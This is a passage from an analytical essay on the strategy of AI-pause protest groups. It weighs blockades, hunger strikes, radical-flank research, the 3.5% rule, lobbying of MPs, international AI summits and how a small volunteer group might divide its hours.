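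Irreplaceable's education fund joined a lawsuit against five AI companies on 12 November, but there doesn't seem to have been a second national protest by early December. The group hasn't published how many walkout participants have done anything since. The most useful figure would be how many of the hosts organize another event by the spring, because fifty people who have learned to run a protest help a new movement more than a few thousand who came once.

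Irreplaceable compares itself with the nuclear freeze campaign of the early 1980s. One researcher, who has taken part in AI protests, spent a few hours on each of several older campaigns and made rough estimates of their influence. He thinks protest raised the chance of President Reagan's turn toward a nuclear freeze by 20 to 40 percentage points, and the chance of the treaties that followed by 5 to 15. Although he is sympathetic to the protesters, he gives them only a minor share of the credit for the treaties.

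### Blockades and hunger strikes

When Black students sat down at whites-only lunch counters in 1960, they broke the rule they opposed, and the stores lost business while they stayed. StopAI's blockades are less direct. More than 100 people demonstrated outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on 19 November 2026, the day its shares began trading. By 2:30 p.m., when most of the crowd had gone, police had handcuffed at least four people for blocking the front doors, including StopAI's co-founder Guido Reichstadter (Pho, 2026, *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*). Blocking the lobby inconveniences staff, but Anthropic trains its models in data centers elsewhere, so the protesters could hope only for publicity and perhaps a trial at which to make their case.

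Prisoners on hunger strike can put pressure on a government because it is responsible for keeping them alive, but a company has no such duty to protesters outside its office. *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (The San Francisco Standard, 2025) reported that three men in the two cities went on hunger strike in September 2025. They got press coverage but no response from Anthropic or Google DeepMind, according to *Inside the AI resistance* (UnHerd, 2026). One commenter in the forum discussion *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned* had doubted that a strike would even get attention, because AI safety wasn't close to becoming a public issue. It is closer now. On 23 November 2026, Elliot Callender, 22, began another strike outside Anthropic. His demands include an end to AI that improves itself and the use of at least 80% of the company's cash and revenue to lobby for a treaty,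 according to *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026). He said he would stop if any one of eight conditions were met, according to *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (TechSpot, 2026). The article's headline mentions a warning that "AI might kill everyone", which would cost Anthropic far less than the lobbying. On the eighth day, Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next large model, a decision it had almost certainly made before he started. He was still fasting two days later, according to *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026).

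### Whether radicals help moderates

Even if a blockade wins nothing for StopAI, it might make PauseAI look more reasonable. The sociologist Herbert Haines called this the radical flank effect. He studied donations to seven major civil rights organizations between 1952 and 1970, and Waging Nonviolence (2022) cites his work as evidence that radicals increased support for moderates. But the law and white Americans' opinions also changed in those years, so donations to moderate groups might have grown anyway.

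*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested the idea in two online experiments with 2,772 people. In one, participants first read about an animal rights group. Some read that it held peaceful marches and teach-ins, and others that it blocked traffic, poured animal blood and entrails on streets, and in some cases advocated violence. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group.

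Average support for the moderate group was 5.01 points among people who had read about peaceful tactics and 5.25 among those who had read about radical ones. The radical tactics had a much larger effect on the group that used them, lowering its support from 3.94 to 2.99. In the second experiment, on climate groups, support for the moderate group similarly rose from 69 to 73 out of 100, and willingness to sign its petition or attend its event rose from 49 to 53.

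The effect came from radical tactics rather than radical goals, which may even have weakened it in the animal rights experiment. Radical tactics raised support for the moderate group by 0.42 points when the group using them had moderate goals, but by only 0.05 when that group wanted to end all use of animals. This difference could be due to chance. If it is real, StopAI may increase support for PauseAI by less than the main result suggests, because StopAI's goal is more radical than a temporary pause.

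Simpson and colleagues also point out that their design makes a contrast more likely, because participants read about the two groups one after the other. A newspaper reader might see StopAI's arrests in November and hear of PauseAI in January. That reader could easily think they were the same people, because the names StopAI, PauseAI and Stop the AI Race are so similar.

Markus Ostarek and colleagues studied the effect outside an experiment by surveying 1,415 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil, a radical climate group, spent a week disrupting the M25 motorway around London in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to identify more with Friends of the Earth. But the study had no comparison group, because almost everyone in Britain could have heard about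 the blockade. A United Nations climate summit was also taking place at the same time, and news from it might have made people more aware of both groups.

Disruptive protests may hurt the activists' image more than they hurt support for the cause. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies, one of 178 Australian students and one of 511 people in Britain. Participants thought worse of activists who blockaded and spray-painted property, but their support for the wider climate movement didn't fall. In experiments by Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, however, extreme protests usually reduced support for the cause too.

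PauseAI's leaders refuse to ally with anyone they expect to foster violence, and say they will publicly break with any group that advocates it. This probably wouldn't stop PauseAI from benefiting from a radical flank, because moderates gain only if the public can tell them apart from radicals. The groups can still make similar arguments, and Climate Matters' *Study of the month* suggests that when radical and moderate climate groups stress the same grievances, the attention radicals attract can help all of them. None of this justifies violence, even as a tactic. The experiments measured people's opinions after they read a description, and didn't cover the effects of a real attack on its victims or on other groups' freedom to protest.

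### What the older movements had

*The case for civil disobedience for the AI movement* argues that AI campaigners may need to break the law, but warns that climate activists have learned not to copy another movement's methods wholesale. Civil rights campaigners had several advantages that AI groups lack.

Civil rights campaigns had visible victims. In Birmingham, Alabama, in 1963, police turned dogs and fire hoses on young marchers, and the photographs helped persuade the rest of the country that segregation was cruel. The method relied on officials who could be provoked, whereas AI companies can lock the door and wait for a blockade to end. The families now suing OpenAI over deaths linked to ChatGPT have suffered visible harm, but their cases are a more obvious argument for safer chatbots than for a halt to AI research.

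The civil rights movement also had decades to build institutions. The NAACP was founded in 1909, 55 years before the Civil Rights Act, and had lawyers and local branches long before the famous marches. PauseAI began in 2023, and some of its members expect a catastrophe within a few years. Training organizers the way Ella Baker did may take too long unless AI progress slows.

Waging Nonviolence (2025) credits Extinction Rebellion's disruption of central London in 2019 with getting Parliament to adopt the language of a "climate emergency" only months after the group's launch. This seems to show that a new group can get results quickly, but older organizations had campaigned on the climate for decades, and Britain already had a climate law. The declaration didn't require the government to do anything.

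Agreeing on a goal is another difficulty. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* notes that climate groups disagree about a lot but all want to slow and reverse global heating. Screenwriters, people living near data centers and researchers worried about extinction have no equivalent shared goal. Irreplaceable is trying to give them one with "Freeze AI". The partners may stay united while no one is offering them concessions, but a law that protected screenwriters and left AI research alone would quickly divide them.

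The campaign against genetically modified crops is a more encouraging precedent, because it had no clear victims either. It never seems to have needed huge crowds, and in the late 1990s it helped bring about a moratorium on approving new crops in Europe. But shoppers gained little from the crops, so supermarkets could drop them without losing much money. Individual governments could also refuse them without a treaty, and some of those governments included Green parties. By contrast, hundreds of millions of people already use AI every week, and a country that stops developing it while others continue may fall behind. The lack of victims may therefore be a smaller obstacle for AI groups than how much they are asking people and governments to give up.

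### The 3.5% claim

Activists often repeat that a movement can't fail once 3.5% of the population takes part. *The '3.5% rule'* (Robson, 2019) helped spread the idea, with examples such as the crowds that brought down Ferdinand Marcos in the Philippines in 1986 and Eduard Shevardnadze in Georgia in 2003. In Britain, 3.5% would be about 2.4 million people, and in the United States about 12 million. PauseAI's largest rally drew at most 1,000 people.

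The figure comes from the political scientist Erica Chenoweth's research on campaigns to overthrow a government, expel an occupying power or win independence. In such a campaign, a huge crowd can persuade soldiers to disobey orders and officials to stay at home. The ruler then can't govern, and the campaign wins when he leaves. A pause in AI development, however, needs a working government to pass laws, inspect data centers and negotiate with its rivals. If protesters brought down the British government, companies in California and China would go on training models. *Social movements and the (mis)use of research* sympathetically criticizes Extinction Rebellion for relying on the same figure.

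The 3.5% rule isn't reliable even for revolutions. Chenoweth (2024), in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, calls it a tendency observed in past campaigns, not a law. More than 6% of Bahrain's population joined an uprising that began in 2011, and it failed. Most successful nonviolent mass movements never reached 3.5%. Protest has also become less successful overall. Harvard's Ash Center says that governments have defeated about 90% of mass movements demanding democracy since 2010.

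Very few campaigns have ever grown so large, so a perfect record is weaker evidence than it sounds. If 20 had passed the threshold and all had won, the true chance of failure could still be as high as 14%, because at that rate 20 straight wins would happen about one time in 20. Crowds may also grow because a government is already collapsing and it has become safer to join in. In that case, a campaign that reached 3.5% for other reasons wouldn't get the same result.

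Convergence's *Magic Number* objects that the rule also ignores how deeply a movement organizes its members. Chenoweth largely agrees, and thinks organization, momentum and strategy are probably as important as numbers and often come first. A few dozen trained volunteers in each of 50 undecided legislators' districts would total only a couple of thousand people, far below 3.5% of any large country's population, but they could meet each legislator several times a year.

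## Choosing between companies, legislatures, summits and the public

Volunteers who visit legislators can't spend the same hours outside an AI company or at a street stall, so a small group has to decide whom to press. The main targets differ in what they can deliver and how quickly. The volunteer numbers below are rough estimates.

| Target | What it can grant | What it fears losing | Volunteers needed to be noticed | How soon it could act |
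|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Safety reports, outside testing, a promise to pause if rivals do | Staff, reputation, its lead over rivals | One well-placed employee, or a few dozen outsiders with press coverage | Days for a statement, months for a new policy |
| Legislatures | Questions, debates, laws | Seats, standing in the party | One to 30 for each legislator | Weeks for a question, a year or more for a law |
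| Summits | A joint declaration, the start of treaty talks | The host's prestige, the attendance of major powers | Thousands, or a few with a government's ear | Only on fixed dates, after months of drafting |
| The public | Recruits, votes, donations | Jobs, privacy, their children's safety | Two at a stall | The same day for a sign-up, the next election for a vote |

Companies can act fastest, but no company can stop its rivals. A legislature can bind every company in its country. Only governments acting together could pause AI everywhere. Their officials settle most of a summit's text before the leaders arrive. The public can't grant a pause, but the people who press companies, legislatures and governments for one come from it.

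### Informing lawmakers or organizing voters

ControlAI and PauseAI both want an international agreement to stop the development of superintelligence, but they disagree about why lawmakers haven't acted. Andrea Miotti (2026), in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, blames an "awareness gap". He argues that countries won't spend money and diplomatic effort on the danger until their leaders understand it, and says many lawmakers had never heard of it before ControlAI briefed them. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* therefore has only two steps. Campaigners design policies against superintelligence, then inform everyone relevant, including lawmakers, civil servants and journalists, and persuade them to take a stance. Anyone can follow the plan without joining ControlAI.

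PauseAI's leaders think a lawmaker can be fully convinced of the group's case and still do nothing, because acting would mean fighting an industry that her own government is courting, and no voter has written to her about it. They say this happened at their conference in the European Parliament in February 2026, where Saskia Bricmont, a Belgian Green member, agreed with them but asked for more public support. Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, used to work in finance and compares politicians to fund managers. A fund manager keeps his clients if he loses money when everyone else does, but goes broke if he loses alone. Similarly, a visible group of worried voters makes it safer for a politician to speak up.

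Bricmont's remark is weak evidence, because people also ask for public support as a polite way to end a conversation. ControlAI's evidence has a similar weakness, because lawmakers give up little by signing its statement.

ControlAI has signed up about 7% of MPs and 6% of peers in the House of Lords. Peers aren't elected, so lawmakers don't seem to need pressure from voters before they will sign. But peers also risk less by signing, so the similar rates don't show that MPs would do something harder without voters behind them.

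An experiment could test the two views against each other. Researchers would randomly divide 400 MPs into four equal groups and record how many in each group later took a political risk, such as defying their party in a vote. The percentages here are invented to show what each view predicts.

| What the MPs receive | If information is what's missing | If visible voters are what's missing |
|---|---|---|
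| Nothing | 2% | 2% |
| A briefing | 20% | 5% |
| Contact from constituents | 5% | 5% |
| Both | 22% | 25% |

The views differ most on what a briefing achieves alone. With 100 MPs in each group, a rise from 5% to 25% would be easy to tell apart from chance. Finding a suitable vote would be harder, because Parliament seldom votes on AI. Whether MPs speak in a debate or table an amendment would be a weaker but more practical measure.

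In practice the groups' methods overlap. Miotti also wants governments to have public demand behind them, and by January 2026 more than 30,000 people had contacted lawmakers through ControlAI's tools. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* says the core issue PauseAI is trying to solve is that politicians lack information and emotional insight, which is close to ControlAI's diagnosis. In Germany the two groups lobby together. They conflict mainly when they compete for the same donations or volunteer time.

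PauseAI's leaders acknowledge that governments can act without a mass movement, as when countries restricted human cloning and the US government imposed a one-off ban on Anthropic's Fable model. But they argue that AI has far more money and national ambition behind it than cloning, and that if one leader can impose a ban overnight, another can lift it just as quickly. Organized voters therefore matter most for keeping a pause in place, which may take years longer than winning one.

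### Backbenchers or ministers

The British government publishes lists of the outside organizations that ministers meet. lgonza and a co-author searched the lists for October 2024 to December 2025 and found at least 530 AI-related meetings with AI companies or groups that favor the industry, and about one with ControlAI. At the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which leads on AI, meetings with industry outnumbered meetings with other organizations by 8.7 to 1. Google and its DeepMind division had 37 meetings there, while all the non-industry organizations combined had 28.

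The gap between 530 meetings and one exaggerates ControlAI's disadvantage. The 530 meetings were spread across more than 50 organizations, so if each meeting involved only one of them, the average was at most about ten. ControlAI also concentrated on backbenchers (MPs who hold no government post). MPs don't have to disclose such meetings, so nobody can say how many backbenchers the companies met. Many of the ministerial meetings may have been about investment or public services, and meeting businesses is part of a minister's job. But the lists leave out special advisers and informal contacts, so they probably miss some of the industry's access too.

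The figures still suggest that a volunteer group shouldn't start by asking the technology minister for a meeting. It would be competing with companies that can offer jobs and data centers. A backbencher has less power but more time, and can sometimes get a minister's attention on the group's behalf. For example, when Alex Sobel withdrew his amendment on emergency shutdowns, the minister agreed to meet him.

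However, backbenchers can't overrule a government with a majority, as the MPs and peers who asked for a superintelligence ban in September found. Backbenchers' support helps most when ministers are undecided or need votes.

Nearly all senior ministers are also MPs, and up to 95 of the 650 MPs can hold a ministerial post. A volunteer who lives in a minister's constituency can skip the queue by asking to see them as a constituent. The minister can't publicly oppose government policy, so the volunteer should ask for something private, such as raising the issue with the colleague responsible.

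### Summits from Bletchley to Manchester

PauseAI's first goal was to get a government to hold a summit on AI safety. PauseAI notes that Britain announced one five weeks after the group's first protest. The summit was held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The protest is unlikely to have caused the summit, because only a handful of people took part. By the time of the announcement, hundreds of AI scientists and executives had signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI, and the prime minister had met the heads of the leading companies.

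Later summits moved away from safety despite larger campaigns. For the Paris summit of February 2025, PauseAI's *Next International Protest* listed actions in 18 places, including New York, Kinshasa and Melbourne. Thirteen people attended the Melbourne protest, according to PauseAI's *AI Safety Protest, Melbourne, Australia*. The volunteers asked delegates to make safety the summit's focus and work on treaties, but the French organizers had already given safety little time. CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit* describes a deliberate shift toward AI adoption and investment.

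PauseAI relied more on emails and petitions before the summit in India in February 2026. Its *India AI Impact Summit 2026* offered a tool for emailing policymakers in 13 countries and asked for independent safety tests, international oversight and binding commitments. PauseAI's *1.000+ signatures and counting!* (2026) reported about 1,000 petition signatures across several countries four days before the summit, which is very few for an appeal to world leaders.

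The resulting New Delhi Declaration had the support of 89 countries and international organizations according to DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India’s Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), or 92 according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Taking stock*. The signatories included the United States and China, but the declaration was voluntary. Safety stayed on the program, although PauseAI had feared it might vanish. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* lists safety and testing among the subjects of several discussions. There is no sign that the campaign put them there. PauseAI promised to publish how many people took part and how many policymakers they contacted, but doesn't seem to have done so.

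A host chooses the agenda for its own reasons, and most of these volunteers lived somewhere else. British groups have a better opportunity in 2027, when their own government will lead the G20, a forum of major economies. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out plans for a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails:

- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in.
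- Developers disclose risks and quickly report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

None of the four guardrails requires anyone to stop developing AI. But the government's AI Security Institute has said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Campaigners could therefore ask for the first guardrail to also require developers to stop training more capable systems until they can show that people will be able to step in. This is close to a pause, but it is based on the government's own principle.

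The best time to ask is early. Ministers disagreed in October about how far AI rules should go and which risks they should cover, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026). The institute plans to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami, which will give technically skilled volunteers a text to comment on. British groups that mainly want a domestic law also have reason to take part. The government wants international agreement first, according to Business Quarter, so a stalled compact could delay a British bill.

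Campaigners can't easily claim credit for the compact. Prime Minister Andy Burnham's plan to broker a global agreement became public a week after his government rejected the superintelligence ban (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). The timing would fit a concession to the lawmakers, but Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had also alarmed the public that month, and in November Burnham pointed to conversations with the institute and the heads of AI companies.

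The compact could also fail entirely, because the G20 works by consensus. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain needs the support of the United States and China. If the compact fails, Swiss volunteers could still lobby their own government, which will host the next AI summit in 2027, according to DGA Group.

### Countries without frontier labs

Australia has no leading AI company for its government to halt, but volunteers there can ask the government to support a treaty. In *AI Summits Need to Take Safety Seriously Again* (2026), Michael and Peter, two directors of PauseAI's Australian chapter, asked Australia's delegation to the summit in India to speak publicly for binding standards and "red lines", such as a ban on AI that improves itself without control. The petition has 6,796 signatures, but it stayed open after the summit, so some may have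 been added later. The request was well chosen because a delegation can make a speech without anyone else's permission.

One of the chapter's directors points out that Australia is on good terms with the United States and trades heavily with China. Another thinks countries such as Indonesia, Vietnam and Singapore could help, because either superpower could accept their proposal without giving in to its rival. ControlAI is trying something similar in Canada. Its *Campaign Statement*, which several MPs and senators support, calls on Canada to negotiate a ban on superintelligence with a system for checking compliance.

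Smaller countries have started treaties before. Canada led the effort that produced the 1997 ban on antipersonnel land mines. Although the United States, China and Russia never joined, the treaty still saved lives because each country that gave up mines made its own land safer. But an AI treaty without the United States and China, which build the most powerful systems, would do little to prevent a disaster.

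A few countries have more direct power. PauseAI points out that nearly all the chips for training advanced AI depend on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Volunteers in the Netherlands can therefore press a government that controls exports the whole industry needs. But they would be asking that government to harm one of the country's most valuable companies and to withstand American pressure.

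One potential donor to PauseAI guessed that a treaty was three times as likely to succeed if it originated with American policymakers rather than Australian ones, but said he had no evidence for the number. If he is right, an hour of lobbying in Australia is as useful as one in Washington if it makes three times as much progress with policymakers. That is possible, since one teacher with no connections has met Australian politicians, while volunteers in Washington mostly meet staffers. The comparison matters more to donors than to volunteers, who are constituents only where they live.

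### Who might take over a broad movement

Companies have a reason to co-opt a movement large enough to influence governments. Critics cite the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress created in 1887 to protect Americans from the power of the railroads. Some historians argue that the railroads later used it to limit competition. AI companies could do the same by setting up a body to regulate themselves and getting it a seat on the panel that decides which research is allowed. They could then block their rivals and continue their own work as "safety research", while the public believed it had won a pause.

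A politician could also take up the demand for a pause and make it partisan. One early advocate imagined Donald Trump adopting the phrase "Pause AI" and his opponents then rejecting the idea because he supported it. The group couldn't prevent this by controlling its name, since anyone can call for a pause.

Some critics prefer quiet diplomacy, which gives outsiders less to take over. But ControlAI's *Designing the DIP* argues that plans to place trusted people in powerful jobs make allies compete for a few positions, and that secrecy keeps society from dealing with the danger. Private talks can also be taken over, and the public is less likely to find out.

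PauseAI's leaders accept that their movement could be redirected, but think an unorganized public would be even easier to redirect. Their main protection is a demand so specific that members would notice if someone changed it. They want policy groups to look for loopholes in proposed treaties, and they teach members to expect companies to claim they have already done what the movement wants. They also stay out of party politics.

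These are sensible precautions, but nobody has tested them against a serious attempt. The word "pause" also leaves open who may continue research and who decides when to resume. PauseAI could publish a short list of exemptions it would never accept, such as letting a company train a more capable model in the name of safety. Members could then use the list to check the Manchester Compact, or any company's proposed pause, on the day it appeared.

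### A hundred hours a month for ten people

Suppose ten British volunteers each have ten hours a month in 2027. They want Britain to support a binding treaty. They live in four constituencies, one of them can explain the technology well, and none of them knows anyone at an AI company. They could divide their time like this:

| Work | Hours a month |
|---|---|
| Meeting their own MPs and following up | 40 |
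| Street stalls and calls to people who sign up | 36 |
| Comments and letters on the Manchester Compact | 10 |
| Checking companies' safety reports against their promises | 4 |
| Planning and keeping records | 10 |

Approaching one MP might take 16 hours: three for letters, nine for three people to prepare for, travel to and attend a meeting, and four for follow-up. So the group could meet all four MPs in less than two months. ControlAI's trained staff persuade about half of the lawmakers they brief. If the volunteers did half as well, they would gain one supporter. They should also ask all four MPs to forward a question about the compact to the minister responsible, because even an unconvinced MP may agree to do that.

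After that, the group would have no new MPs to approach, so its next recruits would be most useful if they lived in other constituencies. A stall in a neighboring constituency may therefore achieve more than one at home, even if the home stall would draw more people.

In the earlier invented example of a street stall, it took 12 to 24 hours of work to recruit each regular volunteer. At that rate, 36 hours a month would bring in between one and a half and three volunteers. A recruit who gives three hours a month takes four to eight months to put in as many hours as it took to recruit them. If G20 leaders meet in the autumn, someone who joins in January can do that before the summit, but someone who joins in August can't. The group should recruit more heavily in winter and spring, then move most of the 36 hours to lobbying by the summer.

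The plan leaves out mass emailing, because the ten people can write only to their own MPs and have just four between them. It also leaves out regular pickets, though a single picket might be worth 20 hours during a big AI news story.

Different assumptions would change the plan. If one member had friends at Google DeepMind, ten hours spent helping a worried employee speak out might be worth more than another MP's signature. A group in Canberra could spend the hours set aside for the compact on its own government's position on a treaty instead. If all ten members lived in one constituency, they would need only 16 hours for their MP and could spend most of the remaining hours recruiting elsewhere.

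The group should check its numbers after three months. If all four MPs have refused to meet, it could spend that time helping recruits in other constituencies approach their own MPs. If six stalls a month have produced no regular volunteers, it should try recruiting through talks or members' friends instead.
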